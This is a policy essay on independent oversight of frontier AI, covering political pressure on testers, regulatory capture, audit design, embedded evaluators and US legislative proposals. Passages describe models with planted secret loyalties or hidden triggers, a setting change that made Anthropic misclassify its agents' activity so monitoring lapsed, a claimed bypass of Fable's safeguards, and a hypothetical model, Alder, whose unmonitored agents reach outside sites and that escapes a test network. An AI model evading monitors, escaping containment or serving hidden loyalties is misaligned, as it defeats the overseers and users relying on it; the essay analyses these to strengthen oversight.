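That December the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act. Within weeks the US trade representative threatened restrictions on European companies, including the French AI developer Mistral, and the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who championed the Act, from entering the country. The ban also covered leaders of three private groups that monitor online hate and disinformation, which shows that a government can put pressure on private watchdogs too.

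So far the pressure has not stopped the AI Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk systems, but dozens of European companies had also asked for a delay. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on time in August 2026, and it questioned more than 30 companies that month. Pressure will be harder to resist if the Commission wants to fine an American provider, or take its model off the market, during a trade dispute.

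### What happened to CAISI?

The American government's tester is even closer to politicians. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It would keep testing models, but it would also support light regulation and represent the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). Its parent institute, NIST (2025), said CAISI would also be the industry's main contact in the government. A CAISI official who finds a serious danger in an American model has a reason to play it down, because a foreign regulator could use the finding to justify regulation.

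The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, makes the director of the NSA responsible for deciding which models count as frontier models and leaves the Commerce Department only a consulting role. Semafor reported that the government finished its framework for voluntary reviews by 1 August but would not say whether it planned to publish it.

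A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews while the government carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible. His letter praised CAISI's reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

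Secrecy can be justified when a report would help attackers, but it can also hide a test that officials have softened. CAISI and AISI still published their joint assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, after the model's release in July. If a government publishes the flaws of foreign models but not those of domestic ones, the public will get a distorted picture even when every test is accurate.

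The leadership changes may also have taught staff to be careful. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that when Collin Burns lost the director's job in April, a Commerce official said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. The Washington Post's explanation was that officials objected to his past work at Anthropic. That may be right, but nobody had to give a reason. According to ABC News, CAISI's staff were reporting to the White House by November.

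### What did the White House do about Mythos?

In April 2026, the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, for a total of roughly 120, but it did not issue a legal order. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* attributes the objection to an anonymous official, who raised concerns about security and computing power. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

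On 12 June the Commerce Department went much further and ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, including its own employees, access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

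David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a dangerous way around Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. Rozenshtein (2026) describes both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* and calls the facts murky.

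The dispute arose despite extensive testing. Anthropic says that the American government, AISI, private organisations and its own teams attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch and found no method that defeated them broadly. But no law specified how serious a partial failure had to be before the government could remove a model, so officials could decide after the fact, using evidence that the public couldn't examine.

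It is hard to tell whether officials were punishing Anthropic. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using the company's models after it sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. But a White House official said "our hands were tied", according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), which partly blames personality clashes.

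Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). On the same day, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions. The request to OpenAI makes it less likely that the government was simply campaigning against Anthropic.

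Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. DW reports that Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them. Anthropic also promised to give federal authorities its frontier models before release and to assign research teams to government priorities (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic had just lost its best products for 18 days, so it wasn't entirely free to refuse a "voluntary" test.

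Such an order could also obstruct European testing. If it had still applied after 2 August, Anthropic would have needed an American licence to let Commission staff test either model under Article 92. A private auditor with foreign staff would have had the same problem.

### Would a government look for loyalties to itself?

A government's leaders may have another reason to interfere, because officials now use AI models to write memos, summarise laws and analyse intelligence. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman worry about models with secret loyalties, which someone has trained to advance a particular person's or group's interests without telling users. Such a model might, for example, leave out evidence that incriminates the politician it was trained to favour.

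One argument is that the American executive branch has good reason to check AI models for loyalty to an AI company or a foreign country, but not for loyalty to the executive branch itself. It also has ways to make companies cooperate. The Pentagon signed agreements with four AI developers in 2025, each worth up to $200 million, and other departments control chip exports and bring competition cases. A company hoping for a contract might add a bias without being asked. Yet CAISI, the NSA and the other official testers all belong to the executive branch.

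Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to create its own technical team with the power to test models the government uses. They cite an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked several teams to find it. Teams with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while a team that could only ask the model questions failed.

The argument includes a motive and a means, but no case of a government planting a loyalty in an AI model. The closest example is the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to remove posts. A company's engineers would also have to take part and could expose the scheme, but few people need to know about it, because a small number of tainted training documents can be enough to plant a hidden trigger.

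Moving the testers to Congress would help less if the president's party controlled both chambers. Under *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), officials whom Congress can remove cannot exercise executive power, so testers there could publish a finding but couldn't order a company to fix its model. Dillingham and colleagues suggest that independent researchers start by testing publicly available models. That is worth doing, but their own example suggests that researchers without the weights could miss a well-hidden loyalty.

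Foreign testers have less reason to protect an American president, and the EU's AI Office can demand a model's weights. A private auditor would also have no direct stake in protecting the president, but the developer that hired it might fear the government. An audit like the one in Illinois, which mostly checks a developer against its own framework, might not cover secret loyalties in a model unless the developer had listed them as a risk.

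### How do companies capture a checker?

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Companies gain a lot from a favourable rule, while each member of the public loses only a little. Suppose a weaker AI test would save ten providers €20 million each and cost 450 million Europeans €1 each in expected harm. The providers would gain €200 million and the public would lose €450 million. Yet almost nobody would spend an afternoon opposing the weaker test to save €1, while a provider would readily spend €5 million lobbying for it.

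Stigler found some support for his theory of regulatory capture in the truck weight limits that American states set in the early 1930s, which tended to be stricter where trucks competed more directly with railways. His theory explains less well why Congress deregulated airlines and trucking around 1980, when many companies in both industries wanted to keep the rules.

As with the trucks, captured rules can be too strict for some companies, because established firms may want rules that keep out competitors. Kahn reports that Sacks has accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". People use the word "capture" so loosely that we need a test for when it applies.

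Daniel Carpenter and David Moss offer a test for capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Anyone who alleges capture should first say what the public interest requires, in enough detail for others to dispute it. They should then show that the rule or decision moved away from the public interest and towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry intended the change and did something that could plausibly have caused it. By this test, a regulator that listens to a company and accepts a good argument is not captured.

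New York's removal of audits from the RAISE Act meets much of this test, since the industry wanted the change and, according to NYU Stern, heavily influenced the negotiations. The test's first step is disputable, because critics thought the audits would do more harm than good. Sacks's charge is weaker, at least as Kahn reports it, because he names no rule that changed in Anthropic's favour. The Code of Practice's exception for "similarly safe or safer" models clearly suits providers, but it may also serve the public by saving scarce evaluators for newer models.

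Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, in which a rule still does some good, from strong capture, in which the public would be better off without it. A lenient AI audit might be worth keeping if it still uncovers a few problems, but it might be worse than no audit if it persuades hospitals to trust a dangerous model.

Companies can also influence a regulator or auditor without lobbying, because both depend on them for information. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that providers make many judgements that look like technical facts. For instance, when GPT-6 Astra refused a dangerous task during a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, which assumes that the model could have done the task. This was cautious, and OpenAI disclosed it, but another provider could count refusals as failures and make its model look safer. An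 AI Office that read only the final scores might never notice. Private auditors have the same problem and also risk losing the client if they ask too many questions.

A shared outlook between regulators and companies is harder to measure. In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, the law professor James Kwak uses the term "cultural capture" for regulators adopting the views of people they admire, meet often or regard as part of their own group. The Next Web noted that AI testers and developers come from the same small pool of people. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside AI companies. Those teams would see much more, but after a year of working alongside the engineers, they might also find the company's explanations more convincing.

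### Does the revolving door make officials lenient?

An official who hopes to work for a company may go easy on it, or may work hard to impress it. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found evidence of leniency at the US patent office, where examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) traced the careers of 336 lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets. They found that those who later joined law firms had generally pursued cases more aggressively, perhaps because the firms wanted lawyers who knew how to fight a hard case.

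AI testers probably face both incentives. Discovering a surprising weakness makes a tester more attractive to AI companies, but a tester who has to judge whether a borderline result should delay a launch has less to gain from being strict. Too few of their job moves are publicly known to show which incentive is stronger.

Private auditors may also be lenient toward companies they hope to work for. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia (2016) found that credit analysts gave inflated ratings to companies that later hired them. An AI auditing firm's employees could have the same incentive, and the firm itself may be lenient to win another contract from the client.

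Former politicians can be useful to companies too. Cédric O, once France's minister for digital affairs, became an adviser to Mistral, which lobbied against strict rules for general-purpose models. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The final AI Act included binding rules, and the three governments may have had other reasons for their proposal, such as wanting a European competitor to OpenAI. But in such a case, political and commercial pressures both favor weaker rules.

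### Which safeguards work?

The best evidence concerns who chooses and pays a private auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with 473 factories. In one group, factories hired auditors as usual, and the auditors reported that 7% broke the limit for particles in the air, when 59% actually did. In the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and repeated some measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less.

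The experiment introduced these changes together, and in the second year it also paid auditors for accuracy, so it can't show which change mattered most. A pollution reading is also easier for a second team to repeat than a judgement about an AI company's safety culture. Even so, the result suggests that some problems with private audits come from letting companies choose and pay their auditors, which a legislature can change.

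**Rotation**, which Europe requires of platform auditors after ten years, has more mixed results. Mara Cameran and colleagues (2015) found that when Italy made companies rotate their financial auditors, new auditors needed about 17% more hours, and the quality of reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than later. An AI auditor would also need time to learn a company's systems, so changing auditors every year or two could do more harm than good. If it had enough staff, the AI Office could rotate those responsible for each provider.

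**Using several evaluators**, as when Europe did its own review of the 737 MAX, works best if the company can't choose the most lenient one. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found that when Fitch expanded and gave companies an alternative to the two largest credit rating agencies, those agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting defaults. Two AI auditors would offer more protection if both had to publish their reports than if the provider could choose which one to release.

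**Cooling-off periods** limit what people can do after they leave a job. EU officials must report any new job they take within two years of leaving, and the Commission can forbid it or attach conditions. Senior officials generally may not lobby former colleagues for a year. For both AI Office staff and contractors, a one-year ban on joining a provider they had evaluated would deter fewer recruits than a ban on joining anyone in the industry. The mixed evidence on leniency is another reason for a narrow rule.

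**Fixed terms** protect regulators from politicians more than from companies. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, wants to make CAISI a permanent unit by law, according to MeriTalk. That would make the centre harder to abolish but wouldn't by itself protect its director. Even legal protection may fail. In March 2025, Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission despite a law that allowed removal only for reasons such as neglect of duty. Members of the EU's scientific panel serve renewable two-year terms and may worry that voicing criticism will hurt their chances of reappointment. A longer, non-renewable term would remove that worry.

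Publication helps against both political pressure and capture if the law sets a deadline. Europe requires the audits of platforms to be published, so outsiders could see the weak benchmarks that platforms had chosen for themselves. If a law had required CAISI to publish at least a summary within 90 days, officials could not have silenced it with an instruction. The law could still let testers withhold details that would help an attacker, as long as they listed what they had left out.

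**Court review** mostly protects companies, because courts can more easily correct a regulator that is too harsh than one that is too friendly. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the June order's legal basis "novel and uncertain". The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet it restricted all foreign nationals. A legal technology company sued on 23 June, only a week before the government lifted the controls. In Europe, a provider can ask the EU's courts to cancel or reduce a fine. Someone who thinks the AI Office has wrongly ignored a dangerous model has a much weaker case, because evaluations are optional.

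### Which danger does each arrangement reduce?

| How someone could bend the check | Regulator-performed evaluation | Mandated private audit |
|---|---|---|
| A leader replaces the person in charge | Easy without a protected term | Difficult, because the company hires the auditor |
| A leader keeps a result secret | Easy unless the law requires publication | Difficult if the law requires publication |
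| A leader stops the checks | The authority can quietly leave its power unused | Legislators must repeal the duty, or officials must stop enforcing it |
| A company takes its business elsewhere | Impossible | Easy unless a public body assigns the auditor |
| A company offers the checker's staff jobs | Possible | Possible |
| A company controls the information | Possible, but the authority may be able to fine it | Possible, but the auditor can report it |

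Requiring private audits reduces the danger of political interference mainly by making it more visible. New York's legislators had to change a bill to drop its audit requirement, whereas officials could pause CAISI's reports without a vote. But private audits are more exposed to commercial pressure, since an auditor that angers its client can lose years of fees. Public testing removes that pressure, although some of it can return through contractors who also work for AI companies. Industry fees can also give companies a say in how a public authority works.

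The better choice depends partly on the jurisdiction. A US law that relied on CAISI alone would be risky while the White House can replace the agency's director and stop its reports. Compulsory audits with published results would be harder for one administration to suppress. The European Commission's AI Office has more protection from sudden orders because 27 commissioners share the major decisions. The greater risk may be that it avoids confrontation. Private audits wouldn't remove that risk, since the Commission would still have to act on a bad report, but a published report would be harder to ignore.

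## How can the two be combined?

Lawmakers can divide the work by type of check. A public authority would run the most sensitive tests of a model, while private auditors would examine the company's management, security and results on routine tests. Stein and colleagues recommend roughly this split after comparing nine industries. The private auditors would still need public control, which lawmakers could provide by spot-checking audits, assigning auditors, placing evaluators inside companies or licensing private regulators.

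### What nine industries do

Eight of the nine cases are American: aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is Europe's system for large online platforms.

Stein and colleagues rated each industry's "criticality", which is high when an accident could badly hurt outsiders, people understand the risk poorly, a company's claims are hard to verify and the evidence is sensitive. The indicators are rough. They measured potential harm by looking up a relevant accident in Britain's National Risk Register, and uncertainty by the length of the industry's technical standards and how many were still in draft.

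They also measured market concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the companies' market shares. For AI, they assumed six companies, two with 25% of the market each and four with 12.5% each. That gives an index of 1,875, compared with 1,000 for ten companies of equal size.

Public authorities did more of the checking in highly critical industries dominated by a few companies, such as aviation and nuclear cybersecurity. For radio devices, private bodies collect and judge the evidence, and the authority only checks them. One likely reason for the difference is that a few large companies need fewer audits than hundreds of small ones, so even a slow authority can keep up.

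Stein and colleagues turn this pattern into three steps for choosing an auditor:

1. Decide how critical the check is. A company should choose its own auditor only if people understand the risk well and the test is standardised.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them quickly. Private auditors suit a large number of checks that don't involve sensitive information.
3. Pick the kind of auditor that fits both answers.

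A private firm could run a standard set of questions through a model's public interface. Testers would need deep access to find out whether the model could help make a virus with its safeguards removed, and the results could help an attacker. Stein and colleagues would give that job to a public body or to experts it appoints.

The study describes what industries do but doesn't measure how well it works. It assumes that an arrangement is effective if it suits the industry's risks. The 737 MAX is a reason for doubt, because the study counts aviation as having heavy public involvement even though Boeing's delegates approved much of the aircraft.

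The division of work can also change over time. According to the study, aviation and healthcare authorities learned from their access to companies, wrote clearer guidelines and gradually left more of the auditing to private firms. An AI authority could likewise start by running the hardest tests itself, then hand them to private auditors once they become routine.

The authority wouldn't have to write every test itself. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that a government developing tests alone can use classified information, but that this approach is expensive and does little to help independent evaluators grow. Grants to outside groups encourage new methods but give the government less control over quality. AI companies have the most expertise, but also the strongest reason to write easy tests.

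### How many people would it take?

To estimate the staff an AI authority would need, Stein and colleagues divided the number of public staff who audit each industry by the industry's revenue. They then scaled the result to the American AI industry, which was worth an estimated $25 billion in 2024.

| Industry | Public auditing staff | Staff per $1 billion of revenue | Scaled to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
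| Nuclear cybersecurity | About 40 | 67 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | About 1,800 | 29 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | About 1,200 | 6.5 | 100–200 |
| Credit ratings | About 30 | 0.2 | Fewer than 30 |

Stein and colleagues conclude that a large jurisdiction would need hundreds of people if AI remained critical and concentrated. The AI Office's safety unit has about 40. Their nuclear estimate is the least reliable, because it is scaled up from a few dozen people and assumes that those people divide their time equally among their duties. The researchers also acknowledge that revenue is a poor guide to workload. If AI companies doubled their prices and released the same models, the estimated number of testers needed would double.

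Their estimates for individual tasks are more useful. Documenting a company's risk management might take one or two people up to four weeks. They expected that within one to three years, a thorough attempt to draw out one kind of dangerous ability could take 10 to 100 people one month. Their proposed split therefore leaves the authority with most of the labour. If the authority put 30 people on each of three risks for four weeks, testing one model would take 360 person-weeks, and testing ten models a year would require about 82 full-time testers.

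### Private audits with public spot checks

In the simplest combination, a company still commissions a yearly audit, but the auditor gives the regulator its full report, test software and records. The regulator repeats a random sample of the auditors' work and any audits that look suspicious, then publishes how often each auditor missed something. The company also has to keep a copy of the audited model so that the regulator can repeat tests on the same version.

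Rechecking a small sample of audits may not deter lenient auditors, however. In the earlier example, an auditor gained from writing a lenient report unless someone exposed more than 60% of the dangers that auditors missed. If the regulator rechecks one audit in five and finds 80% of the missed dangers in those audits, it exposes 16% of all missed dangers. Together with the 20% that people would have traced to the audit anyway, about a third come to light, which is still well below 60%.

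Auditors would therefore still profit from being lenient. To prevent this, the regulator could recheck far more audits or increase the loss to an auditor that fails a recheck. In the example, that loss would have to rise from 100 to about 183, perhaps through fines or a ban from the market. A ban is credible only if other auditors can take over the work.

### Auditors that the regulator assigns

The regulator could instead keep a pool of accredited auditors, assign one to each company and pay the auditor a fixed fee from a fund that the industry finances. The Gujarat pollution experiment is the best evidence for this approach.

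Public tendering can be slow, so Stein and colleagues suggest framework agreements, in which the authority settles the terms with several experts before it needs them. The authority should also assign auditors to work that fits their expertise, because a purely random draw might assign an accountant to judge a biology test.

The main weakness is the small pool of auditors. If only three firms can assess biological risks and two have recently advised the provider, the regulator can only assign the third. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, which may make the shortage worse. An assigned auditor may also exaggerate dangers to please the regulator, as a public contractor might.

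### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators could catch problems that a test just before launch comes too late to prevent. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the Hugging Face incident as an example, though Apollo hopes to do this kind of work itself.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two trials. In one, a single METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR found that changing one software setting caused Anthropic to misclassify the agents' activity, making it much less likely that anyone would monitor it. An outsider who didn't know Anthropic's systems would have had little chance of noticing this.

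That summer METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, but working on site did not guarantee them good access. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

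Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments by evaluators who have the same access as the company's own risk assessors, with a detailed public report at least every three months. Companies worry that evaluators will overhear trade secrets or take them to a competitor. Supervising evaluators, giving them company laptops and making them wait before joining a competitor would help. In American banking, some senior examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised.

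The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and others, calls for several evaluation organisations at each company. Evaluators would have secure funding and protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and they could speak directly to the company's board. The signatories regard embedding as a supplement to other kinds of oversight.

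On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of partners but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

Critics doubt that the evaluators are independent enough. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects that many of the Forum's twelve member organisations have financial and personal ties to the AI industry. He points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that the Forum's independence standard overlooks recent jobs at AI companies and pending job offers. The standard also can't stop an evaluator from worrying that a harsh report will end its access. He calls the evaluations "clearly captured", which is too strong given METR's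 critical reviews of Anthropic. A regulator could close these gaps by choosing the evaluators and guaranteeing their access.

The AI Office is considering what role to play. On 27 November the European Commission invited experts to a January 2027 online workshop on embedded evaluation. The topics include whether a regulator should grade evaluators, how to settle disputes over the scope of their work, and when a provider may redact or delay a report. The workshop does not oblige providers to host evaluators. But the Code of Practice refers to best practice and the state of the art, so if embedding became normal, the Office could argue that a provider should offer it.

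Martino Lena mentions Hungary's proposal to put EU safety teams inside AI companies. This is closer to the US system for nuclear safety, where resident inspectors work for the public regulator. Companies couldn't threaten to stop inviting official teams, but engineers might speak less freely in front of them. Placing two officials at each of ten companies would also take up half of the AI Office's safety unit.

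The teams would probably also need American consent, since an order like the one in June could block their access. According to Bede's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026), the Hungarian minister Zoltán Tanács called on 1 December for an international agreement on developing AI safely. Such an agreement could include rules for inspectors.

### Competing private regulators

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed going further with "regulatory markets". The government would set goals and license private regulators to write and enforce the detailed rules. Every AI company would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The government would revoke the licence of any regulator that failed to meet the goals.

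For instance, the goal might be to stop models from giving untrained people serious help with biological weapons. One private regulator might require companies to remove dangerous material from the training data, while another might require close monitoring of users. The regulators would have a reason to find cheaper and better methods, and could change their rules faster than a parliament could change a law. California's first version of SB 813 proposed a similar but voluntary system.

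The government has to be able to tell whether a regulator is meeting the goals, which is very hard when the goal is to prevent rare disasters. Suppose a lax regulator's clients cause one disaster every 50 years on average, while a strict regulator's clients cause one every 200 years. After ten years, the lax regulator would still have an 82% chance of a clean record, and it might have won most of the market by being cheap and undemanding.

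Officials would therefore have to test models themselves to compare the private regulators. This would require the same scarce experts, although they could concentrate on results and leave the detailed rules to others. Regulatory markets are better suited to frequent, measurable harms, such as a customer-service model revealing people's personal data.

### Three proposals in Congress

The three leading federal proposals in late 2026 would give the American government a much larger role. According to Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December.

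| Proposal | Who tests | Who decides | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | The new regulator arranges evaluations | The government can block a dangerous model, but there are no binding federal safety standards | When the government considers a model dangerous |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | The new regulator arranges evaluations | The government must approve an advanced model | Before release |
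| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators work inside the companies | The government can block a model or limit how fast capabilities grow | During development; most measures would start after 18 months |

The MONITOR Act resembles drug approval and would give officials the same fear of being blamed for letting something harmful through. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials might leave their blocking power unused, a danger closer to the AI Office's. The SAFE AI Act would let officials learn about problems earliest, but 18 months is a long wait, enough for a company that releases a new model every ten weeks to release seven.

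Any of the proposals could produce a combined system without Congress designing one, because they would leave stronger state laws in place. Illinois would still require yearly private audits from 2028, and federal officials would test some of the same companies' models. But the Illinois law entitles even state officials to only a redacted audit report. Unless Congress gives the federal regulator a right to the full report, its testers might never see the audit findings most useful to them.

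### One model from audit to fix

Suppose a provider releases a model called Alder in January. The law requires a yearly audit by an assigned auditor and lets the regulator test any model. In March the auditor compares the provider's computing records with the logs of its internal AI agents and finds that the monitoring software has missed 30% of the agents' activity. Some of the unmonitored agents, which run on Alder, have contacted outside websites.

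The auditor can't tell from the records whether Alder would attack another company if it had the chance. The law requires the auditor to warn the regulator within three days, so the auditor doesn't wait for the final report. A week later the regulator has the full logs, and it spends another four days planning a test. Twelve testers, some of them contractors, then spend four weeks running Alder in a copy of the provider's network. The model breaks out in 6 of 20 attempts.

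The regulator orders the provider to fix the monitoring and cut off the agents' internet access within two weeks. The auditor confirms that the provider has done both, and the regulator tests the repaired network. Another 20 attempts would be too few, because a model that still escaped 10% of the time would have a 12% chance of passing. The regulator therefore automates the test and runs 300 attempts in a week. Even if Alder escaped only 1% of the time, the regulator would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one escape.

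The process takes nine weeks from the auditor's discovery to the last test. By then the provider may be about to replace Alder, so the order should also cover its successors.

The Commission could already carry out the later steps under Articles 92 and 93, after consulting the AI Board. But EU law does not require AI providers to undergo a yearly audit, or their auditors to warn the regulator. Without these requirements, the Commission might hear about the unmonitored agents only after an attack.

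### Where could a danger slip through?

An auditor and a regulator can together find fewer dangers than one of them would alone if each relies on the other. If each independently finds 70% of dangers, together they find 91%. But if each checks less carefully because the other is also looking, and finds only 40%, together they find 64%.

Some problems may go unchecked because the regulator and the auditor each assume the other is responsible. In the Alder case, the auditor could treat the model's behaviour as the regulator's job, while the regulator treated the monitoring of internal agents as the auditor's. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points where providers make judgement calls, such as when to stop testing. Providers would have to explain their choice at each point. A combined law could use the same list to specify whether the regulator or the auditor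 checks each choice.

Confidentiality could also stop a warning from reaching the regulator. An embedded evaluator who has promised to keep the company's secrets may be unsure whether that promise covers a suspicious log. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators first take serious concerns to a senior employee and the company's board, and eventually to the government if those routes fail. That may be reasonable for a voluntary scheme, but in one required by law, the evaluator should be free to tell the regulator at once, whatever the contract says.

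After everyone has agreed on a fix, the provider may promise to install it, the auditor may record the promise, and the regulator may close the case before anyone tests the repaired system. The law can prevent this by making the regulator responsible for confirming that every serious problem has been fixed, even if an auditor does the testing.
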